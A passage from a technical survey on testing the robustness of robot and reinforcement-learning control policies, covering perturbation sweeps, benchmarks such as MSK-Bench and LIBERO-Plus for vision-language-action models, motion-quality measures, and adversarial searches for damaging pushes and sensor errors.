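- Torque modulation multiplies each joint's torque by a random factor, fixed before the walk begins.
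- Blows strike a random part of the body at random moments.

The perturbation grew in proportion to time, so a controller that lasted twice as long withstood a perturbation twice as large. Pankov trained ten neural controllers and averaged 100 trials for each controller and test. The controllers had similar gaits, returns and energy use but differed widely in how long they stayed upright, so Pankov calls the average return a poor indicator of stability. The result shows that return cannot identify the more stable policies among those that all walk well without perturbation, but it doesn't rule out a link between return and stability among policies of very different quality.

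Pankov also built a second version of each controller, which steers the walker back towards paths recorded during training. These versions withstood about four times as much torque noise and modulation as the originals, and blows about twice as strong. Each one required 10,000 recorded points and no new training.

A ramp test finds the breaking point quickly but tends to overestimate it, because the force keeps rising during the time the machine takes to fall. In the one-variable example, suppose a fall means that x exceeds 5. Any constant force above 0.714 would eventually cause a fall, but if the force rises by 0.01 per step, it has reached 0.87 when the fall comes. At 0.001 per step, the recorded value is 0.74. A ramp test therefore needs a stated rate, and its results are most useful for comparing controllers on the same ramp.

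### Noise and weaker muscles in a simulated body

*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that control a simulated human body through 416 muscles, in 22 tasks such as standing, running and climbing stairs. It separately varied the size of three perturbations: random noise on the actions (0 to 0.20), random noise on the observations (0 to 0.10) and random scaling of the muscle forces (0 to 0.20). The robustness score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the area under the curve of success against perturbation size, averaged over the tasks.

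| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 52.0% | 48.4% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Area, action noise | 46.7 | 53.1 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Area, observation noise | 43.4 | 38.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Area, muscle forces | 34.8 | 39.8 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| Area, average | 41.6 | 43.7 | 11.4 | 3.1 |

The four columns are learning algorithms. DynSyn-SAC succeeds more often than DepRL, but DepRL has a higher average robustness score and copes better with two of the three perturbations. The differences are small, and Ou and colleagues warn that their results do not imply statistical dominance.

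The area depends on both skill and robustness, because a policy that fails without perturbation also fails with it. Dividing the average area by the success rate gives 80 per cent for DynSyn-SAC, 90 for DepRL, 89 for SAC and 93 for PPO. By this measure PPO is the most robust, although it almost never succeeds, so neither the area nor this ratio is enough alone.

Averaging can also hide curves that cross. Ou and colleagues compared DepRL with a version in which a language model kept adjusting the reward during training. DepRL stayed upright longer under action and observation noise, but the version with the adjusted reward stayed upright longer under the larger changes in muscle force.

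### Changed joints and body shapes

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, studied policies trained partly on recordings from a robot with different dynamics. They first tested an existing method, IGDF, on a simulated one-legged hopper. After training, they changed how the hopper's joints move, with three levels of change called easy, medium and hard. The score fell by 40.9 per cent at the medium level and 72.4 per cent at the hard level. With only a tenth of the recordings from the robot itself, the losses were larger at every level.

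They then compared their method, DROCO, with two others, IGDF and OTDF, on a two-legged running robot. Some of the training recordings came from a version of the robot with altered joints.

| Method | Unperturbed score | Drop, easy joint change | Drop, easy body-shape change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 19.3% | 42.1% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | over 50% | 62.4% |
| IGDF | 47.6 | over 50% | 78.9% |

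OTDF scores highest without perturbation, but after the body-shape change DROCO scores about 39, OTDF about 30 and IGDF about 10. DROCO therefore has both the highest score after the change and the smallest percentage loss, which need not go together when the unperturbed scores differ. DROCO lost more than twice as much performance to the body-shape change as to the joint change. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the training recordings, which included altered joints but no altered body shapes.

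### From lists of challenges to shared test suites

The pattern for these tests goes back to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which suggested perturbations for four simulated machines, such as making a walker's leg unresponsive or increasing the track friction for a cart that balances a pole. The paper noted that the possible perturbations are "effectively endless" and that some could make a task impossible to learn.

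*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) introduced a software suite that combined delays, noise, stuck or dropped sensors and changed physical parameters in the same task. The scores of two learning algorithms fell drastically even at the smallest settings. The experiment tested how well algorithms learn under these conditions, so a controller trained under clean conditions and then frozen may respond differently.

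Later suites cover more tasks and more places where a perturbation can enter. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment's dynamics. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, it tested four robust algorithms and did not cover delays. Their own library adds delays and has 17 robust algorithms, all under one protocol. *OmniPiano* (2026) lets a tester perturb simulated hands that play the piano by changing gravity, fingertip-key friction and each hand's starting position, and combine these changes with signal noise. The fingering that the policy must follow stays the same, so the functional measure keeps its meaning.

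A test suite can still cover only the perturbations its designers thought of. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) tested 21 trained agents under eight conditions, including action noise of 1, 3 and 4 per cent and a force of 5 newtons on the torso, and described the space of possible perturbations as effectively unbounded. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of methods depends on which part of the interaction changes, and that no method was best under every change. They argue that robustness claims should name the changes tested, since good results under one change don't establish robustness to another.

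### How units, ranges and baselines shape the verdict

The size of a perturbation means little without its unit. Chen and colleagues give three kinds of observation noise the same label, 0.10. The first is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the signal's own units. The second has a standard deviation of a tenth of each signal's usual spread. The third is uniform between −0.10 and 0.10, so its standard deviation is only 0.058.

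In the one-variable example, the loop withstands a constant force of up to 0.71 and a constant sensor offset of up to 3.57. If real forces reach 0.1 and real offsets reach 1, the loop can handle about seven times the expected force but less than four times the expected offset. Relative to the perturbations expected in use, it is therefore more robust to forces, even though its raw limit for offsets is five times as large.

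A perturbation's effect also depends on how often it changes, because the example loop amplifies slow signals most. A random sensor error with standard deviation s gives x a standard deviation of 0.81s if the simulator redraws the error at every step, but 1.4s if it draws the error once and holds it for the whole episode.

Labels such as "easy" or "level 1" can refer to perturbations of different sizes in different tasks. In Chen and colleagues' grid, the harshest level for a one-legged hopper reduces actuator strength to 60 per cent, while the mildest level for an arm that reaches towards a target reduces it to 40 per cent. An average over all tasks at "level 1" therefore combines very different changes.

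Researchers can choose the range of perturbations from measurements of the real machine or from the range used in training. For a robot with two arms, Chen and colleagues took a delay of 83 milliseconds and a command noise of 0.020 radians from hardware logs and made these the second of four levels, so the sweep covers both milder and harsher conditions than the robot meets. They also trained some walking policies with friction between 0.2 and 1.1 and delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, then tested them with a friction of 0.1 and a delay of 80 milliseconds. Tests outside the training range show how quickly performance falls in conditions the policy has not seen, whereas tests inside it mostly show whether training worked.

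The choice of comparison group can also change the conclusion. One family of robust algorithms in the library, which learn a generative model of the dynamics, scored 9.8 points more than the average standard algorithm. But they all build on the same strong standard algorithm and beat that one by only 2.5 points, so most of their apparent robustness came from it.

A functional measure such as success rate can hide differences between policies. Two policies that open a drawer with a robot arm both succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes under perturbation, but one kept its use of the joint limits within the allowed budget in 84 per cent of episodes and the other never did. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, tested driving controllers on a simulated track with sudden patches of ice. They recorded the car's tracking error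 and how much of the track it covered before losing control. Distance is more informative than a yes-or-no result when most controllers eventually fail, but it depends on where the ice patches are.

### Combined perturbations

Forces, parameter changes and sensor errors can have a joint effect that sweeps of one factor at a time do not predict, as can changes in gain and delay. In the one-variable example, the joint effect can be larger or smaller than those sweeps predict.

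| Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|
| Force of 0.5 | x settles at 1 |
| Growth factor of 1.4 | x returns to zero after a small displacement |
| Force of 0.5 and growth factor of 1.4 | x grows without bound |
| Force of 0.8 | x grows without bound |
| Sensor offset of 0.5 | x settles at −0.7 |
| Force of 0.8 and sensor offset of 0.5 | x settles at 0.9 |

A larger growth factor lowers the maximum constant force the loop can withstand. For a growth factor a between 1 and 1.7, this maximum is (1.7 − a)/0.7, which is 0.71 at a = 1.2 but only 0.43 at a = 1.4. The sensor offset raises this limit for a positive force, because it makes the controller start pushing back sooner.

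*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) tests robots that act on camera images and instructions. It applies each perturbation alone and then all of them together, with the same values and from the same starting state. This separates failures that already occur under a single perturbation from those that only the combination causes, and the paper describes both kinds. Average success rates can't separate the two because they don't show which starting states failed.

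Chen and colleagues tested their strongest policies from online and offline training on two combinations of perturbations. For the one-legged hopper, they changed friction, mass and actuator strength and added pushes, torque noise and a delay of one or two control steps. The changes in dynamics lowered the score more than any other single source. Delay alone lowered it by about two thirds, since a hopper that corrects its balance too late falls over. For the pushing arm, changes in dynamics again lowered the score most, and moving the goal lowered it by about a quarter. In both tasks, the full combination was worse than any of its parts and left both policies below half of their unperturbed scores.

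Testing every combination of perturbations is rarely possible. With six factors at five sizes each, a full grid needs 15,625 settings, while varying one factor at a time needs 25, counting the unperturbed setting once. Chen and colleagues instead drew all the factors at random from ranges published for earlier robot projects. These ranges can be extreme. For the pushing arm, joint damping varied from 0.02 to 1,800 times its normal value, so the low combined score for that arm is weak evidence of how the policy would cope with ordinary wear.

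## Changed camera views, scenes and instructions in robot models

Friction, torque noise and delay have units, so a tester can increase them in steps and plot the result. Many newer robot controllers work from camera images and written instructions, and moving the camera or rewording an instruction has no comparable scale.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions into motor commands. Developers usually start from a network trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Early models output motions as discrete symbols, much like words, while more recent ones output continuous values (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026, *Is Success All You Need?*). Many models predict a chunk of several actions at once, and the robot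 carries out some or all of them before the model processes a new image.

The usual test is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. It has four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial suite varies the position of a bowl, the Object suite varies the item to pick up, and the Goal suite varies what the arm does with the same few objects. Most tasks in the Long suite have several steps. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Several models succeed in more than 95 per cent of runs, but the test conditions closely resemble the training recordings.

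### Why pixel differences are a poor measure

Results from Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, suggest that a simple measure of image change, the norm of the pixel differences between the old and new images, would predict little about the effect on a model's output. The researchers gave a vision-language-action model called π0.5 clean and degraded camera images and compared the joint angles it predicted with those in a human demonstration.

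Haze at full strength mixes an average of 47 per cent light grey into the image, so a pixel with a brightness of 50 out of 255 brightens by about 70. Haze changed the error in the joint angles by at most 8 per cent. Motion blur barely affects the average brightness and mostly alters pixels near edges. However, it raised the error by 15 per cent at a fifth of its full strength and by 134 per cent at full strength.

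A pixel norm measures how much an image changes but ignores how the robot should respond. Turning the camera a few degrees alters almost every pixel, although the arm should still make the same movement. Sliding a bowl five centimetres alters only the pixels around the bowl, but the arm has to reach somewhere else. Instructions have no natural norm, because replacing two words can change which object the robot should fetch, while rewriting the whole sentence can leave the task the same.

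### The seven changes in LIBERO-Plus

Benchmarks therefore use named kinds of change. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined seven kinds in *LIBERO-Plus* and used them to generate 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks. The table gives success rates for two of the models they tested, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and for a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| Change | What varies | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Newer model |
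|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance (up to double), position around the scene, direction (2 to 10 degrees) | 56.4% | 13.8% | 69.7% |
| Robot | joint angles at the start | 31.9% | 6.0% | 66.0% |
| Language | longer, indirect or more complex wording | 79.5% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 88.7% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Background | textures of the room and table | 93.3% | 81.4% | 93.3% |
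| Noise | blur and other image distortions | 75.8% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Layout | added objects, or a moved target | 74.2% | 68.9% | 82.1% |

Without any change, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 per cent of runs and π0 in 94.2 per cent. Camera and robot changes reduce success the most because they alter the geometry that links the image to the movement the arm needs. The newer model expresses its movements in a local frame computed from the image instead of the room's fixed frame, and it improves most under these two changes.

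Overall scores have risen since 2025. The best of the original models succeeded on 69.6 per cent of the variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 per cent for a model with no extra training on the variants, about 17 points below its 96.75 per cent on standard LIBERO.

Fei and colleagues also sorted the variants into five difficulty levels, based on how well four models did on them. Success falls with difficulty level for those four models because of how the levels were defined. Plotting success against level therefore cannot show how quickly performance falls as a camera moves further. For a sweep, a physical measure such as degrees of camera rotation is a better horizontal axis.

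A model's success rate can drop only slightly after a change because the model largely ignores the input that changed. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well on the Object suite as it did with the original instruction. When they instead changed the object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell to almost zero because the arm usually still went for the original object. The model seemed robust to rewording partly because its motion depended little on the words.

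Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

(success with both changes) × (success with neither) < (success with one) × (success with the other)

For example, if a model succeeds in 97 per cent of unchanged runs, 80 per cent of runs with one change and 60 per cent of runs with the other, the measure is negative when success under both changes is below 49 per cent. The measure was consistently negative for the pairs tested, so the changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

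### Success rate and the quality of motion

Success rates also don't show changes in how the arm moves. In one of Higham and colleagues' examples, the arm drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate, and the run still counts as a success. They measured the motion in successful runs under all seven LIBERO-Plus changes. They tested π0.5 and a model called VLANeXt on all four suites, but OpenVLA-OFT only on the Spatial suite, because it succeeded too rarely under the changes.

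Each task had 50 unchanged runs, and each changed variant had two runs, or one for changes of layout. For every successful run, they calculated:

- the duration in simulated time
- the length of the path travelled by the gripper, and by the joints
- the total distance the gripper's fingers opened and closed
- the jerk of the gripper and of the joints

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk wears out the machine faster. With x(t) as the gripper's position at step t and Δt as the time between steps, the mean jerk is the average over the run of

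‖x(t+3) − 3x(t+2) + 3x(t+1) − x(t)‖ / Δt³

Here Δt is 0.1 seconds, so Δt³ is 0.001, and an error of 1 millimetre in a single position can add 3 metres per second cubed to the calculated jerk. Positions in a simulator are exact, but on a real arm a tester would have to filter out sensor noise before calculating it.

For each task, Higham and colleagues calculated the percentage change in each measure's average, then took the median over the ten tasks in a suite. They also counted the tasks with a statistically significant increase. They judged significance with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group of runs tend to be higher than those in another, and corrected for testing many tasks at once.

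The camera change on the Spatial suite shows why success rate alone is not enough. Brackets give the number of tasks with a significant increase.

| Changed camera, Spatial suite | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the change | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Success with the change | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% (10) | +4.2% (7) |
| Gripper's path length | +6.1% (7) | −3.0% (0) |
| Gripper's mean jerk | +24.1% (7) | +3.2% (5) |
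| Opening and closing of the gripper | +37.8% (9) | +2.5% (0) |

The success rates of π0.5 and VLANeXt fell by almost the same amount, but π0.5's motion changed far more. On the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt under changes to the background, camera, robot and image noise, yet its jerk rose more in every case. The increases in jerk are percentages relative to each model's own unchanged runs, so they don't show which model moves more smoothly overall.

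Drops in success and changes in motion are only moderately related. Higham and colleagues ranked 63 combinations of model, suite and change by drop in success and by each motion measure, then calculated the correlation between the success ranking and each motion ranking. The correlation would be 1 if the two rankings agreed exactly and 0 if they were unrelated.

| Motion measure | Correlation with lost success |
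|---|---|
| Opening and closing of the gripper | 0.56 |
| Gripper's jerk, 95th percentile | 0.54 |
| Duration | 0.52 |
| Gripper's mean jerk | 0.43 |
| Joints' mean jerk | 0.40 |
| Joints' path length | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Gripper's path length | −0.03 (not significant) |

The 63 combinations come from only three models and share the same tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 63 independent experiments would be.

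Studying only successful runs creates a more serious problem, because motion can seem to improve when the robot fails more often. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in all 100 runs with the original camera view. In 80 runs it moves cleanly, with a jerk of 1, and in the other 20 it fumbles and recovers, with a jerk of 3, so the average jerk is 1.4. If a changed camera view makes every recovery fail, success falls to 80 per cent and the average jerk in successful runs falls to 1, an apparent improvement of 29 per cent.

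Longer or less direct instructions for the Spatial suite reduced VLANeXt's success rate from 99.2 to 75.1 per cent, while the mean jerk in its successful runs fell by 8.1 per cent. Successful runs also became more alike under some changes of lighting, background, wording and layout. Higham and colleagues suggest that fewer runs may have recovered from errors and gone on to succeed, and that the models may also have responded to the change in a narrower range of ways. The camera change instead made successful runs more varied in duration, jerk and gripper movement for every model and suite.

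### Collisions and clutter

Failed runs can contain the most dangerous behaviour. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 80 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot in furnished rooms. They counted a collision if the robot moved another object by more than 1 centimetre, rotated it by more than 0.1 radians, or pressed on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. In the cluttered scenes, they placed 6 to 15 extra objects where the arms had to move.

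| | π0.5 | π0 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, clean scene | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Success, cluttered scene | 61% | 47% | 40% |
| Success without collision, clean scene | 66% | 56% | 47% |
| Success without collision, cluttered scene | 48% | 33% | 28% |
| Runs with a collision, clean scene | 12% | 15% | 9% |
| Runs with a collision, cluttered scene | 32% | 45% | 39% |

Clutter lowered π0.5's success by 9 points and its collision-free success by 18. Most of the drop came with the first 6 objects. π0.5 collided in 32 per cent of runs on tasks with several steps, compared with 19 per cent on single-step tasks. The whole increase came from failed runs, so it would not have shown up in successful runs alone.

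Li and colleagues also changed the images, objects and instructions on 12 of the tasks. New wording lowered success by 6 to 8 points, changed objects and textures had almost no effect, and changed images raised success by 3 or 4 points. If each condition had the benchmark's usual 40 runs per task, the standard error of the unchanged score would be about 2 points, so the gain from changed images could be due to chance.

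On LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, changes to the camera hurt performance far more than changes to the wording. The image changes in *RoboPRO* were milder and included lighting, slight blur and a random shift of up to 5 pixels per frame, but no new camera position. In an image 224 pixels wide that covers 45 degrees, 5 pixels correspond to about 1 degree, while LIBERO-Plus turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. The shift also changes with every frame, so its effects partly cancel out over time, unlike those of a camera that stays in the wrong place.

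Rewording an instruction has less effect when the scene already reveals the task. Higham and colleagues' results for VLANeXt are consistent with this. With reworded instructions, the model succeeded in 84.2 per cent of runs on the Object suite but only 50.2 per cent on the Goal suite, where every task uses the same objects and only the instruction identifies the right task. A benchmark in which each scene has a single likely task will therefore understate how much a model depends on its instructions.

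### Changes during a run

LIBERO-Plus applies each change before the run starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also introduces 20 kinds of change while the robot is moving, such as shifting the target or adding an obstacle. These changes lowered the success rates of all 17 policies in the comparison, by 26.5 points on average.

The effect of a change can depend on its timing. The model LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3 per cent of runs when the camera was in the wrong place from the start, but in 60.8 per cent when the camera moved during the run. The pattern was reversed for changes to the object's target location, with success in 56.7 per cent of runs when it moved before the run and 29.2 per cent when it moved during the run.

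One experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* froze the camera image just before the change and held it for an eighth of a normal run. If a policy makes good use of new images, freezing the image should lower its success.

| Change during the run | π0.5, live | π0.5, frozen | Cosmos Policy, live | Cosmos Policy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves | 50.4% | 41.3% | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Object drops | 65.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 3.8% |
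| Camera moves | 16.3% | 38.8% | 75.8% | 85.6% |
| Obstacle appears in the path | 21.1% | 41.3% | 9.0% | 50.0% |

Live images helped when an object moved or dropped, but the policy succeeded more often with frozen images when the camera moved or an obstacle appeared. In the last two cases, the unfamiliar image may have disrupted the policy more than the change itself did.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* summarises the experiment by subtracting the benefit of live images in unchanged runs from their benefit in changed runs. The result is usually negative, but it is hard to interpret because success rates cannot fall below zero. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4 per cent of runs with live images and none with frozen ones, so live images helped by 5.4 points, compared with 51.5 points in unchanged runs. The difference is −46.1 points, mainly because the policy almost always failed after the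 change. The success rates are more informative than this difference.

Another experiment varied how many actions a policy carried out before it processed a new image. Under five kinds of change, the average success rate of five policies was 21.6 per cent when they carried out every predicted action, 24.1 per cent when they carried out half, and 19.2 per cent when they carried out an eighth. The best interval depended on the policy. Processing images more often should let a policy react sooner, but each new prediction may also follow a different route to the object and interrupt the current movement.

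The benchmark also tested three responses to a change:

- Holding still raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of the five policies and lowered it by 15.7 for OpenVLA-OFT.
- Retrying, which replays the actions of an earlier run without the change, lowered success by 16.8 to 40.8 points.
- Returning the robot to its pose before the change moved success by less than 3 points for four policies and lowered it by 31.6 for OpenVLA-OFT.

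π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 per cent of runs when it paused after the target moved, but in only about 73 per cent when the target was already displaced at the start. A pause alone should not make a displaced target easier to reach, so the higher figure looks too good. The change may have ended, or not fully taken effect, before the policy resumed.

The average for retrying combines two opposite results. For π0.5, replaying the old actions gave a success rate of 98.8 per cent when only the camera moved and 0 per cent when the target moved. A replay does not use camera images, so changes to them have no effect on it, but it also cannot adjust when the target moves.

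Combinations of changes again lowered success rates more than single changes did. When the geometry of an opening and the colour of objects changed together, all five policies succeeded in only 9.2 to 12.9 per cent of runs, although each had managed at least 69.6 per cent under either change alone. This result needs caution because success on only one of the eight test tasks would give 12.5 per cent, so the combination may have made the other seven nearly impossible in the simulator.

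Extra training helped with some changes much more than others. Training π0.5 on examples of five kinds of change raised its success rate on separate test tasks from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent when there were obstacles in the path, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent when the camera was wrongly calibrated.

### Degraded images in simulation and on a real arm

The quality of real images can change from moment to moment. Fang and colleagues simulated this with seven degradations: rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and image compression. At each step, the current degradation has an 80 per cent chance of continuing, and otherwise one of the other six replaces it, so each lasts five steps on average. Its strength also drifts slightly.

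DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, was tested on eight simulated control tasks. Its average return fell from 769 with clean images to 594 when one image degradation lasted the whole run, and to 562 when the degradation changed during the run. The drop varied widely between tasks. The return fell from 749 to 13 for a running two-legged "cheetah" robot, but only from 543 to 483 for a robotic finger that spins an object.

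Fang and colleagues then trained a network on pairs of clean and degraded images to repair the images before they reached the controller. It raised the average return under switching from 562 to 730. On a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, they ran 20 trials per condition with and without a version of this network.

| Condition | Cube into box | Cube, repaired images | Cup onto coaster | Cup, repaired images |
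|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Added motion blur | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Repairing the images from both cameras took 1.3 milliseconds, while π0.5 needed 116 milliseconds to compute its actions. The blur was the same artificial kind the network had seen in training, but the dimmed room was a real change in lighting.

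Tests on the real arm also showed that artificial degradation can be a poor substitute for physical degradation. Without repair, π0.5 succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials when software darkened the images to 90 per cent of full strength, but in none of 40 trials in the dimmed room with added noise. It also succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials when the degradations switched, so DreamerV3's large performance loss in simulation did not carry over to this model and task.

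### Comparison with incremental gain

Incremental gain, the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input between two runs, is only a loose guide to these tests. Fang and colleagues' comparison of joint angles comes closest to this measure, because they gave the same model a clean and a degraded version of each image and kept the model's random draws the same. This control matters because two different random draws on the same clean image changed the predicted joint angles by 0.65 degrees, about as much as typical degradations did with fixed draws (0.63 degrees).

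That comparison still measures the network's sensitivity and leaves out the arm's movement. It also shows that no single ratio describes blur, because the rise in error per unit of strength is almost twice as large at full strength as at one-fifth strength.

The success-rate tests include the whole control loop, but they compare averages over groups of runs, while incremental gain concerns the worst pair. An average can stay high even if a tiny camera movement makes the robot fail from one starting position.

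Contact can also make the incremental gain infinite, even for a policy that succeeds almost every time. A gripper that closes one millimetre further to the left may miss a cup's rim, so an arbitrarily small change in input can decide whether the cup reaches the coaster or falls. Timing can exaggerate the difference between two runs. If the arm makes the same movement half a second later in one run, the two runs are far apart at many moments although both do the job equally well. Higham and colleagues' measures avoid this problem by summarising each run in a few numbers, but two quite different paths can have the same length and jerk.

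A small incremental gain is not always desirable. A controller that replays a recorded movement has zero gain from the camera to the commands, and it fails whenever the target moves. The arm should make the same movement when the camera or lighting changes, but a different one when the object moves or the instruction names a new target. A tester can avoid this conflict by choosing an output that should stay near zero in every case, such as the distance between the object's final position and the place the instruction specifies.

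## Searching for the most damaging perturbation

An optimiser can search for the most damaging perturbation within limits set by the tester. A sweep instead covers settings the tester chose, and a random test covers randomly generated ones.

### Why random tests understate the risk

In the one-variable example, a steady force of 0.8 carries x past 5, the point of no return, in 16 steps. If the force keeps its strength but its direction is random at each step, the chance that 16 given pushes all point the same way is 1 in 32,768, so a 50-step run will almost always pass. White noise also rarely pushes in one direction for long, which is why it gave a ratio of 1.15 instead of the true gain of 2.

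Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a simulated four-legged robot walking on flat ground. They pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis in four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, and a brief impact. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials. They then trained a neural network to choose the pushes within the same limits, and the robot fell every time.

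Random sampling works well when failures are common. Zapolsky and Drumwright (2016), in *Particle Traces for Detecting Divergent Robot Behavior*, simulated 400 random variants of a walking machine without motors, changing 15 physical parameters at once. Many variants fell, mostly at about 2 and 8 seconds, when a foot typically scuffed the ground. A grid over all 15 parameters would have required far too many simulations. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading test cases evenly when nobody knows where failures occur, because testing only the hardest tasks can miss some failures.

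### The search problem

Let w be the whole list of perturbations in a run, such as the force at every step, and let L(w) be the resulting loss in the functional measure. The search problem is

maximise L(w), subject to |w(k)| ≤ ε at every step k

The tester can also limit the total energy of w or how fast it changes. Three force components, updated 50 times a second for 10 seconds, give 1,500 unknowns, so trying every combination is impossible. The methods below differ mainly in how they narrow the search.

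### Altered sensor readings

In 2017, Huang and colleagues showed that small changes to screen images could mislead neural networks that play video games. The basic method uses the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to each number in the input. The attacker (the program that chooses the perturbation) shifts every number by ε in the direction that makes the network's preferred action less likely. A stronger version takes many small steps and brings the input back within the allowed range after each one. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for such attacks, the many-step version often does more damage, and altering only a few of the inputs can be enough to cause damage.

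Both versions evaluate only the network's output at one moment. In the one-variable example, a sensor error of size ε changes the command by 0.7ε whether the error is positive or negative, so this kind of search rates both signs equally. But an error that keeps the same sign moves x by 1.4ε, three times the 0.47ε swing caused by an error that alternates in sign.

In 2020, researchers formalized this problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the plant follows its true state but the policy receives an altered version of it from an allowed set. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that earlier attacks fell short of the worst case because they relied on the assumption that the policy would perform about as well under attack as without it.

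When the policy is frozen, choosing the perturbations is a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that a 2021 study trained an attacker this way. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes later attackers, including one from 2024 that links its perturbations from one step to the next.

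### Attacks on walking robots

Shi and colleagues also trained attackers with reinforcement learning. The attacker loses a point for every step the robot stays up and earns points for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. Their main target was a walking policy from a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. The attacker could alter the walking command by up to 0.5 metres per second, the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, and the forces on its feet by up to 15 newtons. Altering only one of these never made the robot fall, but every combination of two or three did.

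The attack on commands and orientation estimates also worked on the real robot. Both the simulated and the real robot lost their balance when the orientation error could reach 3 degrees, and neither did when it could reach only 2.

People found such attacks difficult. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each with a joystick to topple a simulated robot running a simpler policy. Three succeeded, and their attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A trained attacker with similarly limited information took 1.4 seconds. The method also toppled a simulated robot with a conventional model predictive controller, so the weakness is not specific to neural networks.

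In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a trained attacker could push a simulated four-legged robot with up to 50 newtons at any point on its torso, in any direction. Without a safety filter, the robot stayed safe in only 16 per cent of runs. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 runs with preset pushes of 50 newtons. The controllers differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the attacker. Even so, a claim that a robot "withstands 50 newtons" means little without a description of how the tester chose the pushes.

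### Planning over a moving horizon

The most damaging sequence of perturbations can begin with a harmless one. On simulated stairs, Shi and colleagues' attacker first turned the robot towards the edge, then toppled it. A search that scores each push only by its immediate effect could miss this sequence because it would not favour the turn.

An attacker without a trained network can plan with the simulator. It calculates the best sequence of pushes for the next N steps, applies the first, and plans again from the new state. Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers (2017), in *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game*, solve planning problems of this kind by repeatedly approximating the dynamics around the current trajectory. They used a horizon of 150 steps for a wheeled robot. Too short a horizon makes the loop seem more robust than it is, just as a short recording gives too low an estimate of its gain.

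### Putting a price on disturbances

The tester can also let the attacker use any strength but charge for it:

payoff = Σ|e(k)|² − γ² Σ|w(k)|²

The attacker chooses w to maximize the payoff, and γ sets how heavily the disturbance is penalized. For a linear loop that starts at rest, the energy gain is the smallest γ that keeps the payoff finite. If γ is above the gain, the penalty on every disturbance is at least as large as the damage it does, so the largest possible payoff is zero. If γ is below the gain, some disturbance has a positive payoff, and doubling that disturbance quadruples the payoff, so the payoff has no upper limit.

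The one-variable example shows this in detail, as long as the actuator has force to spare. Suppose that the best payoff from state x is px². The attacker then chooses w to maximise

x² − γ²w² + p(0.5x + w)²

The best choice is w = 0.5px / (γ² − p), and p must satisfy

p² − (1 + 0.75γ²)p + γ² = 0

This equation has a usable solution only if γ is at least 2, which is the loop's gain.

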